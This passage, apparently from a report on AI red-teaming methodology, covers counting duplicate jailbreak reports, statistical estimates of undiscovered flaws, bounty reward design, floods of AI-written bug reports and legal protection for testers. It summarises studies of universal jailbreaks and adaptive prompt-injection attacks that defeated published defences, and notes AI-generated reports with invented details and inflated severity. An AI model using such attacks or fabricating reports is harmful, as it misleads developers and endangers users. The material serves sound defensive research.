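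They used these overlaps to calculate an effective number of attacks. Ten equally successful attacks count as ten if they have nothing in common and as one if they are identical. If every pair overlaps by 0.5, they count as 10² ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8. The adjustment matters when attacks share techniques. In one set of tests, Timm and colleagues found 385 "universal" jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, each of which worked on at least 75% of the requests in some area of harm. All 385 drew on the same 67 techniques, so they can't represent 385 separate weaknesses.

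The test closest to the definition of a duplicate is whether one fix stops both attacks. The developer repairs the weakness behind one attack, then reruns both many times, because an unreliable attack may fail by chance. The developer also has to check that ordinary requests still work. Otherwise, blocking the assistant from reading any email would count as a fix for reports 1 to 8.

The result depends on which fix the developer chooses. Teaching the filter to read one cipher stops report 9 but not report 10, while a filter that understands everything the assistant understands could stop reports 9 to 12. The test is fairly clear in ordinary software, where a fix is usually a change to particular lines of code, but retraining a language model changes many things at once and may stop an unrelated attack by accident. Outsiders usually can't run the test. A sensible compromise is to remove exact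 copies by hash, use embeddings to suggest groups, have people decide which groups share a cause, and publish the count at each stage.

### How common duplicates are

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied security reports for the web browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). They used the developers' labels to identify duplicates and removed repeats by the same person. Duplicates made up 15.4% of valid reports for Chromium (3,905 of 25,358) and 20.8% for Firefox (1,262 of 6,066).

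*Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) gives a higher duplicate rate for bug bounties in general, 30% to 40% of submissions, and attributes the duplicates to competition between finders. The two rates have different denominators. The browser data exclude invalid reports, and more than half of the browser reports came from the developers' own staff.

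Only 4% to 12% of browser flaws had a second, independent finder, depending on the browser and the type of release. Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, then became rare but continued for a long time. Atefi and colleagues conclude that a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others can stay hidden for years.

A count of reports doesn't show this pattern. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a large test of safeguards against jailbreaks, mentions 113 jailbreak reports that came through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Those reports could describe 113 different weaknesses or a few that many people found.

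### Estimating the total from two groups

Suppose groups A and B attack the same model without any contact. Group A finds 40 flaws and group B finds 30, of which 12, or 40%, are also on A's list. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, A found about 40% of them, so the total would be about 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which divides the product of the two counts by the overlap (40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100). Biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. In the example, the two groups found 58 different flaws (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unfound.

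The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. If there were 100 flaws, chance alone would put the overlap between 8 and 16 about 95% of the time, and the estimate between 75 and 150. Mistakes in matching reports can also change the estimate. If the organisers fail to match four of the 12 shared flaws because the reports describe them in different words, the estimate rises to 150.

### Estimating from flaws reported once or twice

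Most contests have many participants, who don't divide neatly into two groups. Suppose the participants in one contest send in 150 valid reports of 60 distinct flaws. Thirty flaws have one report each, ten have two, and the other 20 share the remaining 100 reports.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw by dividing the number of flaws reported only once by the total number of reports. Here that is 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. If you take out one report at random, its flaw will be missing from the other 149 only if no other report described it, which is true of 30 of the 150 reports. The next report will be compared with 150 earlier reports instead of 149, so its chance of describing a new flaw is about the same. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

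Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of flaws. With *n* reports of *S* distinct flaws, *a* of them reported once and *b* reported twice, it is

*S* + ((*n* − 1) ÷ *n*) × *a*² ÷ (2*b*).

In the example, this is 60 + (149 ÷ 150) × 900 ÷ 20, or about 105, so at least 45 flaws are missing.

The formula comes from a simple case in which all flaws are equally easy to find. If each flaw gets an average of *m* reports, the numbers of flaws with zero, one and two reports should be in the ratio 1 : *m* : *m*²/2. The number with no reports is then the square of the number with one report, divided by twice the number with two. When some flaws are harder to find than others, more flaws go unreported than this predicts, so Chao1 gives a minimum.

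By this estimate, the 60 known flaws are at most 57% of the total, but they would account for about 80% of future reports. If 45 flaws are still undiscovered, each would appear in fewer than one in 200 reports on average. A related extrapolation formula predicts that another 150 reports would reveal about 22 of them.

It is easy to confuse the number of flaws still missing with the number that the next few reports will reveal, especially in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) tried several estimators on 15 answers that a language model gave to one question. On average, the next five answers would contain only about one new meaning. Chao's estimate was higher because it estimates all the meanings still missing.

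### Testing software as a search for species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Ecologists surveying a rainforest catch some of its insects and estimate how many species they missed. Böhme treated each input as an insect and each path an input took through the code as a species.

In one test, he ran a popular fuzzer for a week on a program that reads image files. The table shows his counts and the totals that Chao1 gives for them.

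| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Found once | Found twice | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not given | not given | 5,408 |

The fuzzer found no crashes, and after 24 hours the chance that the next input would take a new path was below one in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if any input that caused an error would count as a new species (here, a new path), the chance of a new species is an upper limit on the chance of an error, even when a test finds no errors.

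The estimated totals were fairly accurate, but they erred in both directions. The 12-hour estimate was about 18% above the final one. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since the fuzzer later found more paths than that. A likely reason for the errors is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, instead of sampling at random. Participants do much the same when they build on an attack that nearly worked. Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as testing continued.

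Progress can also jump. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. A crowd's results could jump similarly when someone discovers a technique that exposes a whole group of flaws.

Böhme also points out that the estimates cover only what the fuzzer can generate. Estimates based on a crowd's findings likewise cover only the flaws that those participants could find with the tools and instructions they had. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) has since used similar methods to estimate how much language models know but have not yet shown in their answers.

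### What makes the estimates wrong

Lincoln–Petersen assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is false for browsers. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences in how often different types of browser flaw were rediscovered. If some flaws are easy to find, both groups find them, and the large overlap makes the estimated total too low.

Suppose there are 20 easy flaws and 150 hard ones. Group A finds 15 easy and 25 hard flaws, group B finds 12 easy and 18 hard, and by chance they have nine easy and three hard ones in common. The counts are again 40, 30 and 12, so the estimate is again 100, but the true total is 170.

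Copying also makes the estimated total too small. If six of the 12 flaws reported by both groups are shared only because members of group B read about them on a forum, B found 24 flaws independently, six of which A also found. The estimate should then be 40 × 24 ÷ 6, or 160. Chao1 is even more sensitive to copying. If participants copy ten of the 30 flaws that had one report, and each copy adds one report, no new flaws are found, but there are now 20 flaws with one report and 20 with two. The estimated number of undiscovered flaws falls from 45 to ten.

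Participants can produce similar results without seeing each other's work. Sprague argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that people who rely on the same few AI models share those models' blind spots. Sprague is the chief executive of HackerOne, which sells access to human bug hunters, but the statistical point is sound. Shared tools increase the overlap in what participants find, and a flaw that all of them miss does not appear in the data.

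Other conditions make the estimated total too large. If group A works only in English and group B only in Thai, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then divides by zero. Quick repairs also raise the estimate, because nobody can rediscover a flaw that no longer exists. The browser developers fixed about 20% of flaws within five days of the first report.

Reward rules can also remove repeat reports. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes how bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Someone who suspects that a flaw is already known then has little reason to report it. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary software development, where bug trackers encourage people to reproduce each other's bugs. According to Sprague, HackerOne now gives priority to people with a record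 of valid, non-duplicate findings, which makes repeat reports even less attractive.

In the example with 150 reports, suppose nobody files the second report for five of the ten flaws that had two. That leaves 35 flaws with one report and five with two, and the estimated total rises from 105 to about 182. If nobody ever files a repeat, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is 100%, however few flaws remain undiscovered.

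Copying and missing repeats push the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Collecting data that can support an estimate

Organisers can limit copying by dividing participants at random into two groups with separate forums and keeping successful attacks private until both have finished. Both groups should attack the same version of the model on the same tasks, and the developer should hold back any fixes until the end. Organisers should log every independent repeat, even if it earns no prize. They should count each person only once per flaw, so that repeated reports from one person are not counted as independent discoveries.

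Differences in difficulty are harder to deal with. In the example with 170 flaws, separate estimates would correctly give 20 easy flaws (15 × 12 ÷ 9) and 150 hard ones (25 × 18 ÷ 3). In practice, organisers would have to guess which flaws were hard, perhaps from the type of harm or the number of attempts that finders needed. The estimate for the hard flaws also depends on an overlap of only three. An overlap of two would have given 225, and four about 112.

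An easy way to check the method is to use the first half of a contest to predict how many new flaws the second half will produce. Böhme tested his forecasts this way. If the prediction fails, the estimate of the total probably isn't reliable either. Whatever the method, it is best to publish the estimate as a range, along with the rule for duplicates.

### No failures in 300 tries

A search that finds no flaws produces no duplicates to count, but it can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails on 1% of some kind of input, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tries is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result less likely. So 300 random tries without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided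 by the number of tries.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the 300. Suppose one input in a billion defeats the model every time. Random tries will almost certainly miss it, and the failure rate on random inputs is far below 1%. But an attacker who knows that input will succeed on the first try. Attackers look for such inputs by reading the model's refusals, revising their attempts and borrowing from other people.

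Timm and colleagues measured how much skill in choosing attacks can matter. Of 1,000 random combinations of their techniques, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 (1.8%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red teamer then chose 500 combinations of the same techniques, of which 385 (77%) worked on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini. An attacker with good judgement would therefore succeed far more often than the random combinations did.

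Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the rule of three, Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that finding one, if it exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. This estimate assumes that the attacker tries attacks from this collection in random order. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which the researchers expect to work better against the strongest models. They say their results don't guarantee security.

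The same caution applies when a contest does find flaws but every one has at least two reports. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new flaw is then zero, and the Chao1 estimate of the total equals the number already found. That would be good evidence that these participants had found all the flaws they could, but not that the model had no others.

Anyone who claims that no flaws remain should therefore report how much searching was done. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimated the hours from its logs, counting a participant as active in any short interval with at least one query. It chose the interval length by comparing the results with the hours that participants reported in a survey, which may themselves be too high. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of harmful tasks on which an attacker has succeeded at least once against the number of strategies tried. A curve that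 is still rising at the end is a clear sign that the search stopped too early, while a flat one shows only that this kind of search had stopped finding anything new.

### People against automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original studies of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed lists of attacks or weak automated methods. In the new tests, attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

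Their results for GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, show that a model can resist one attack on every task and still be vulnerable to others. One standard attack text failed on all 80 tasks. By the rule of three, that text's success rate on tasks of this kind is below about 4%. An automated search, in which a language model kept revising the attack, then succeeded on 75% of the tasks.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AI agent would come across during a task, then watched how the agent responded. Each successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The shortest successful attack on each challenge also won $200, and competitors could take over that prize by finding a shorter one.

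The organisers wanted to encourage innovation, but this rule also rewards people for shortening an attack that already works. For example, many of the competition's 265 successful attacks on a defence called Spotlighting may be shortened versions of the same idea. The rule also discourages long attacks, which might have exposed different weaknesses.

People and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Each combination was broken by at least one person, while the search broke 20 (69%). Testing with the search alone would have missed the flaws in the other nine.

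This doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search. Hundreds of people may have attacked each combination, which would make at least one success likely even if each person's chance was small. The search had only one run of up to 800 queries. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues say that the search's results varied a lot from run to run and that it would probably have done better with several runs. The search also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, so one with a current model might miss less.

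The competition also shows that a success rate can hide successful attacks. On one travel task, the published rate for GPT-5 is 0.0%, both with and without a defence, yet the paper reports that competitors beat every challenge. Presumably a few attacks worked out of a very large number, and the rate rounded down to zero.

Adding human judgement doesn't always broaden a search. In the FAR.AI tests, the expert's attacks worked best on the same models and areas of harm as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 out of a possible 1. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weak points the random search had already exposed. But the expert was limited to the same 67 techniques, whereas the competitors in Nasr's study could write whatever they liked.

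Different groups of people also miss different flaws. Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders and the browser developers' own staff reported significantly different types of flaw, which is a good reason to use both. Real attackers most often exploited a part of Firefox that appeared relatively rarely in outsiders' reports, but the researchers could identify only 18 exploited flaws in that browser, too few to be sure of the pattern.

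## Prizes, bounties and what participants are paid to find

Participants who work for money look for whatever earns it, so the reward rule partly determines which flaws appear in the data. A company that pays only for reports of data leaks will hear about leaks, even if its chatbot gives bad medical advice far more often. Organisers use at least six reward rules, often in combination.

| Payment for | What it attracts | What it leaves out | How people can game it |
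|---|---|---|---|
| Every success | Many examples, quickly | Hard targets | Rewording one attack that works |
| The first success | Speed, and a search for uncrowded targets | Independent repeats | Sending a thin report early to claim priority |
| The shortest attack | Compact versions of known tricks | Attacks that need length | Trimming somebody else's idea |
| Severity | Effort on serious faults | Common faults with mild effects | Exaggerating the damage |
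| A well-argued report | Evidence of a pattern | People who can't write or program well | Long, polished text with little behind it |
| Time spent | Steady work, including failed attempts | Extra effort on hard problems | Idling, or overstating hours |

When participants are paid for every success, they can earn more by rewording a known trick than by finding a new one. Suppose a participant needs five hours to find a trick that works and two minutes each time she rewords it. At $50 per success, she earns $50 in the first five hours and $1,500 in the sixth. The $50 tier at DEF CON in 2024 had this problem, but it also encouraged people to continue. McGregor and colleagues believe that one participant, a security engineer, would have given up without the small payments. He later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. They recommend keeping some reward for single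 failures but limiting it.

Paying only the first finder removes the profit from copying but makes income uncertain. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* points out that several people may spend weeks on one bug when only the first report will earn anything. If ten equally fast people each spend ten hours on the same $1,000 flaw, they earn an average of $10 an hour. A $1,000 flaw that takes 40 hours but has only one person looking for it earns that person $25 an hour. The rule therefore encourages people to work on neglected targets, which helps discovery, but it also gives them a reason to submit before checking how far a problem extends.

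*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* describes the security researcher Andy Ozment's proposal for a reward that starts low and rises until somebody reports the flaw. If the reward starts at $500 and rises by $100 a week, the finder of a flaw reported after ten weeks receives $1,500, and nobody has to judge how difficult it was to find. Finders could wait for a higher reward, but they would risk losing all of it to someone else. It is hard for organisers to set the starting reward and weekly increase without knowing how many people are searching.

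Hourly pay suits measurement better than prizes because participants earn as much for a failed attempt as for a successful one, and so have less reason to avoid assigned targets. An organiser with $30,000 could pay 100 people $20 an hour for ten hours of assigned attacks, then offer the remaining $10,000 as prizes for new flaws. The assigned attacks would produce a success rate, and the prizes would give people a reason to try something difficult.

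### What happened when Google tripled its top rewards

The best evidence on how finders respond to money comes from ordinary software. In July 2024, Google raised the highest posted rewards in its main bug bounty by about 200%, after leaving them almost unchanged since 2013. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the vulnerabilities Google received before and after the change. Their data for 2023 and 2024 covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities reported by 487 people. They also looked at two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

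Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the increase, a rise of roughly 37%. The researchers tested whether the monthly count jumped, or began to climb faster, in July 2024 and found no definitive evidence that the new rewards caused the rise in the total. The result was clearer for high-value bugs, whose number rose and responded strongly to pay. The researchers measured this response as elasticity, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. For example, if payments rose by 50% and serious bugs by 75%, the elasticity would be 1.5.

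Some of the extra high-value bugs came from experienced participants who switched to more valuable targets. Others came from a few very productive newcomers, although the number of newcomers didn't rise. Wang and colleagues suggest that people were choosing between competing programmes, so Google may have drawn some of this work away from other companies. They ended the main study in 2024, partly to avoid the effect of the AI tools that spread the following year.

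A developer that triples its reward for prompt injection, for example, should therefore expect more reports of it, and perhaps fewer of other problems, even if the model stays the same. Comparing report counts before and after the change would make the model look as if it had become weaker. Higher rewards may also achieve little where extra effort doesn't improve results. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which higher bonuses worked if online workers believed that trying harder would improve their results.

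### Falling returns and a few prolific finders

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and their co-authors studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, after which the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. However, Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and that of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

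Later bugs paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them. If each discovery makes the next one 20% less likely and 10% more valuable, the expected payment falls by 12% each time, because 0.8 × 1.1 is 0.88. After ten discoveries, it is 28% of its original value. At some point, a sensible finder will leave for a newly launched programme, where there are still easy bugs to find.

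A decline in reports to an AI developer's bounty is weak evidence that its model has become safer, since the people searching for flaws may have left. The developer would need to know how many people were still searching and for how long. A long-running bounty also can't be compared fairly with one that opened last month.

Valid finds often come from very few people. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, published figures on its bug bounty in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and earlier posts. In its first five and a half years, from April 2019, the programme paid 27 people $84,260 for 69 vulnerabilities. One of them found 25 of the vulnerabilities and earned 35% of the money, and the top five earned 69%. If the top finder had chosen a different project, curl would have had the same flaws, but its bounty would have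 produced about a third fewer findings.

Even so, bounties can be good value. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) cites an early analysis that found companies' bounties cost-effective compared with hiring more security staff, and *Observations From an Online Security Competition* cites evidence from Finifter and colleagues that bounties are economically efficient. But the cost of running a bounty includes reading reports that turn out to be wrong, and AI has changed that cost.

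### The flood of AI-written reports

The average curl reward was $1,220, so a made-up report with a 0.5% chance of acceptance was worth about $6 to its sender. That would hardly justify an afternoon of writing, but it is enough to justify two minutes with a chatbot. Three or four members of curl's security team typically spent at least half an hour each on every report.

Of the programme's first 477 reports, 15% described real vulnerabilities. In 2025, that share fell below 5%, and by July about a fifth of the year's submissions were what Stenberg called "AI slop", reports full of invented details. At 90 minutes of combined work per report, finding each real vulnerability took the team about ten hours at a 15% confirmation rate and 30 hours at 5%.

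curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Penalties hadn't worked, because people who lost their reputation on HackerOne, or got banned, could open a new account. Stenberg also considered a suggestion to charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was sound. A $10 deposit would deter somebody with a 0.5% chance of winning $1,220, but somebody with a 5% chance would still expect to make about $51. Stenberg rejected fees because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because some people with real findings would be unable or unwilling to pay.

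In early February, Stenberg posted that the first data suggested ending the bounty "may not make much difference", as LWN reported. By April, the made-up reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports was double its 2025 level. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports that were confirmed at 15% to 16%, about where it was before the flood.

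The end of the bounty may not explain the better quality, because AI tools were improving at the same time. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trends. Money can't fully explain the original flood of reports either. According to HackerOne's figures, paying projects such as Ruby and Node had no comparable rise in reports during 2025. The volume at curl also kept growing after the bounty ended, and by October 2026 it had reached about ten reports a day for a time, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

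Most of the new reports are accurate, but many exaggerate the importance of their findings. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that AI involvement was visible in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, and that the tools are still poor at distinguishing ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities. People also have this difficulty. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the team could quickly place over 90% of recent years' submissions below "high" severity, and reporters almost never understate a problem. In late October, curl began directing reports of low and medium severity to a public page, where anyone can help assess them.

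In November 2026, Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from its free service that scans open-source projects with AI. The batch is an unusually clear test because there was no reward at stake. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdicts on the 45 claims.

| curl reports | Number | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bounty, April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
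| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The scanner had found something real in 41 of 45 cases, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities, and the other 36 (80%) were ordinary bugs. In another case it had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it reported. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which somewhat lowered the share of vulnerabilities. But earlier in 2026 only about 43% of reports had described ordinary bugs, and the increase to 80% seems too large for the stricter standard to explain alone.

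Organisers of red teaming should expect similar reports about models. Participants can already use AI to write an attack, run it repeatedly and describe the results at length, so many of their reports will describe a real failure but exaggerate its significance. Reports will also overlap. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) lists duplicates from people running the same tools as one of curl's current problems.

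### Sorting the reports

One response to the flood of AI-generated reports is to restrict who can submit or who gets the best rewards. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The platform Bugcrowd filters submissions to its commercial clients by each submitter's past success. McGregor and colleagues recommend such a filter for flaw reports too.

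Filtering by reputation saves time but disadvantages newcomers, who may have the most unusual ideas. Reputation may also affect the verdicts. *From Reviewers' Lens* examined 9,942 published reports from 316 programmes and found that people with higher reputations got slightly more favourable decisions. Reports with nearly identical content sometimes got different decisions. Its researchers call this evidence preliminary, and experienced reporters may also write better reports. But an AI model trained to copy past decisions would probably learn any favouritism and inconsistency in them.

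Using AI to discard weak reports works best when most reports are invalid. If 5% of 200 reports are valid, a filter that discards 80% of the invalid reports and 10% of the valid ones leaves 47 to read and loses one real flaw. If 15% are valid, the same filter leaves 61 and loses three. The lost flaws may also be the most novel, since they are the least like the filter's training data. Organisers can estimate the loss by having people read a random sample of the discarded reports.

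Rerunning a reported attack is a safer way to assess it than judging how the report is written. AI-written reports to curl now often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce. OpenAI uses its own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A similar system for red teaming could rerun every reported attack 20 times before anybody read the report. This would expose invented results and attacks that succeeded by luck, but people would still have to decide whether the behaviour was a flaw.

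### Paying for security faults and for model behaviour

AI developers run two kinds of bounty, one for security faults, such as a bug that lets a user read another customer's data, and one for bad behaviour by the model itself. An engineer can usually fix a security fault and check that it is gone, but bad behaviour may need retraining, which may only make it rarer.

OpenAI's first bounty covered only security faults. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as explaining that safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report those problems through a separate form and offered no reward for them.

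In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty. It covers agents that carry out harmful actions, prompt injections that take over a user's agent or leak the user's data, and replies that reveal confidential information about the model's reasoning. It excludes jailbreaks. Outside the listed categories, OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. The programme therefore pays for model behaviour mainly when that behaviour resembles a security fault.

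A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This helps OpenAI screen out flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that could do damage if repeated. The threshold also needs a stated number of reruns, which the announcement doesn't give. With 20 reruns, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would fall short about 41% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass about 24% of the time.

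When the safety programme launched, it offered up to $7,500, according to Quinn, while the top reward for a security fault was $100,000. OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical faults more than quadrupled on average. A critical fault in a core product can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI also multiplies the base payment for high-quality reports, pays regular finders more through a five-tier loyalty scheme, and runs short campaigns that offer extra money for testing new features.

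Those bonuses combine several of the rules in the first table. The quality multiplier rewards evidence that engineers can use, the campaigns recreate the early rush of a new programme, and the loyalty scheme gives productive finders a reason to stay once the easy faults are gone. If Google's experience is a guide, the increase will bring in reports of more serious security faults. It may also draw skilled people away from studying model behaviour, where the highest public reward is a small fraction of the security maximum.

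Developers have paid more for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden questions. OpenAI handles these through private campaigns on particular harms, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. For ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its test questions on biology and chemistry. If a prize like this goes unclaimed, nobody submitted a method that worked on all ten questions, but participants could still have found a dozen methods that each worked on nine.

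Anthropic has published more about the results of its bounties than most developers. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked fully on all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025, Anthropic put a newer version of the safeguard online for anyone to attack. Four people passed all eight levels within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000. These results show that one unclaimed prize is weak evidence of what later participants will find. Because the two groups attacked different versions of the safeguard, we can't conclude that the public was better at attacking than the invited group.

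Most other published outcomes are totals. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each. A total like this could double because a company received twice as many reports or because it paid twice as much for each. To interpret the total, readers would need the number of valid, invalid and duplicate reports in each category, and the prices at the time.

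### When the sponsor sets the rules

Model developers usually pay for the prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest that Gray Swan opened in October 2026. Kahn reports that Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

Sponsors can weaken the evidence even if they never interfere with the judging. A company can enter its most robust model, exclude the harms it expects to do badly on, or set a success criterion that few attacks meet. If it also controls publication, it can report only the contests in which no attack succeeded. If each contest had a 30% chance of ending that way, a company that ran ten would have about three good results to publish, and each report could be accurate.

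Participants may also adjust their behaviour to suit the sponsor. Gray Swan offers training certificates and invites its best performers to join paid testing work. These rewards are useful, particularly to people without a technical background, but someone who hopes for an invitation has a reason not to criticise the companies that provide the work. In November 2026, OpenAI went further by choosing the outside testers and supplying their tools. *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* says that researchers from the firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in its systems. The testers may therefore miss any weaknesses that the models fail to detect.

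The case for sponsors is that outsiders can't do much of this work without them. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model, remove a safeguard to see how the model behaves without it, or fix the flaw. At DEF CON in 2024, representatives of OLMo's safety programme sat on the judging panel. They had an obvious interest in rejecting reports, but they could also find the overly permissive filter setting and change the model card on the spot. An independent panel would have had to ask the developer to do both. Sponsors also have a commercial reason to want real flaws found, because attackers will look for the same ones.

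How much a sponsor's influence matters depends on the claim. A recorded attack that succeeds on a named model is good evidence of a failure whoever paid for it, and more convincing still if the sponsor would have preferred a different result. A ranking of models, or a claim that a search found nothing, depends much more on the choice of targets and rules. For those claims, a sponsor could announce the scope, exclusions and definition of success before the contest, and commit to publishing the counts whatever they are. Government institutes can hold the full data, as they did for Gray Swan's March 2026 results. Neither step requires the sponsor to give up control of access or repairs.

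### Who can afford the legal risk

People who test a model without an invitation may break its terms of use, and the company can close their accounts. In the United States, they may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Security researchers had similar fears about testing software, and McGregor and colleagues point out that hackers and companies took decades to build the cooperative relationship they have today.

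These risks affect some people more than others. Suppose a freelancer would lose $5,000 of work if a developer closed her account. If an unauthorised test has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, it costs her $100 on average. A 10% chance of a $500 bounty is worth only $50, so she stays out. A specialist whose employer provides a spare account and a lawyer faces almost no such cost. Terms of use can therefore exclude the independent, less wealthy participants whom organisers say they want, and organisers can't tell from the data that those participants' reports are missing.

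In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make a legal promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a researcher who loses access can't finish a study, even if no lawsuit follows. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, independent reviewers such as universities would approve researchers in advance or hear appeals against suspensions, so the developer would not decide alone who counts as genuine.

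*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, added proposals for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover far more than security, and a shared system for sending a report to every developer it concerns. The shared system matters because an attack that works on one model can also work on others, while a bounty gives the finder a reason to tell only the company that pays.

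Adoption has been partial. The open-source form that Longpre's team built is available, and OpenAI's safety bounty gives people an approved way to report some model behaviour. HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research in January 2026, which companies can adopt. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether that policy protects someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, since bias isn't normally a security problem.

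A bounty's scope is a poor substitute for a general promise to protect researchers. OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, and researchers have to apply to join the private campaigns that cover them. McGregor and colleagues argue that protection should extend to independent testing even where a company has no formal programme. Otherwise, developers will decide which flaws outsiders can safely look for, as well as which they are paid to find.

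## Publishing findings without helping attackers

Organisers who log every attempt, rerun the successes and check the verdicts end up with a collection of working attacks. Outsiders need that collection to check the results, but criminals could use it too.

### A reusable attack and a dangerous answer

Information is dual-use if it can be used for both research and harm. In red teaming, the term covers both working attacks that other people can reuse and the dangerous answers those attacks draw out, such as instructions for making a weapon.

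An attack can be reusable even if it produced nothing dangerous. Dziemian and colleagues' competition tested indirect prompt injection in simulated inboxes, shops and code repositories. The record of a successful attack may show only that an assistant marked a simulated email as read, but someone could adapt the text to attack a real assistant.

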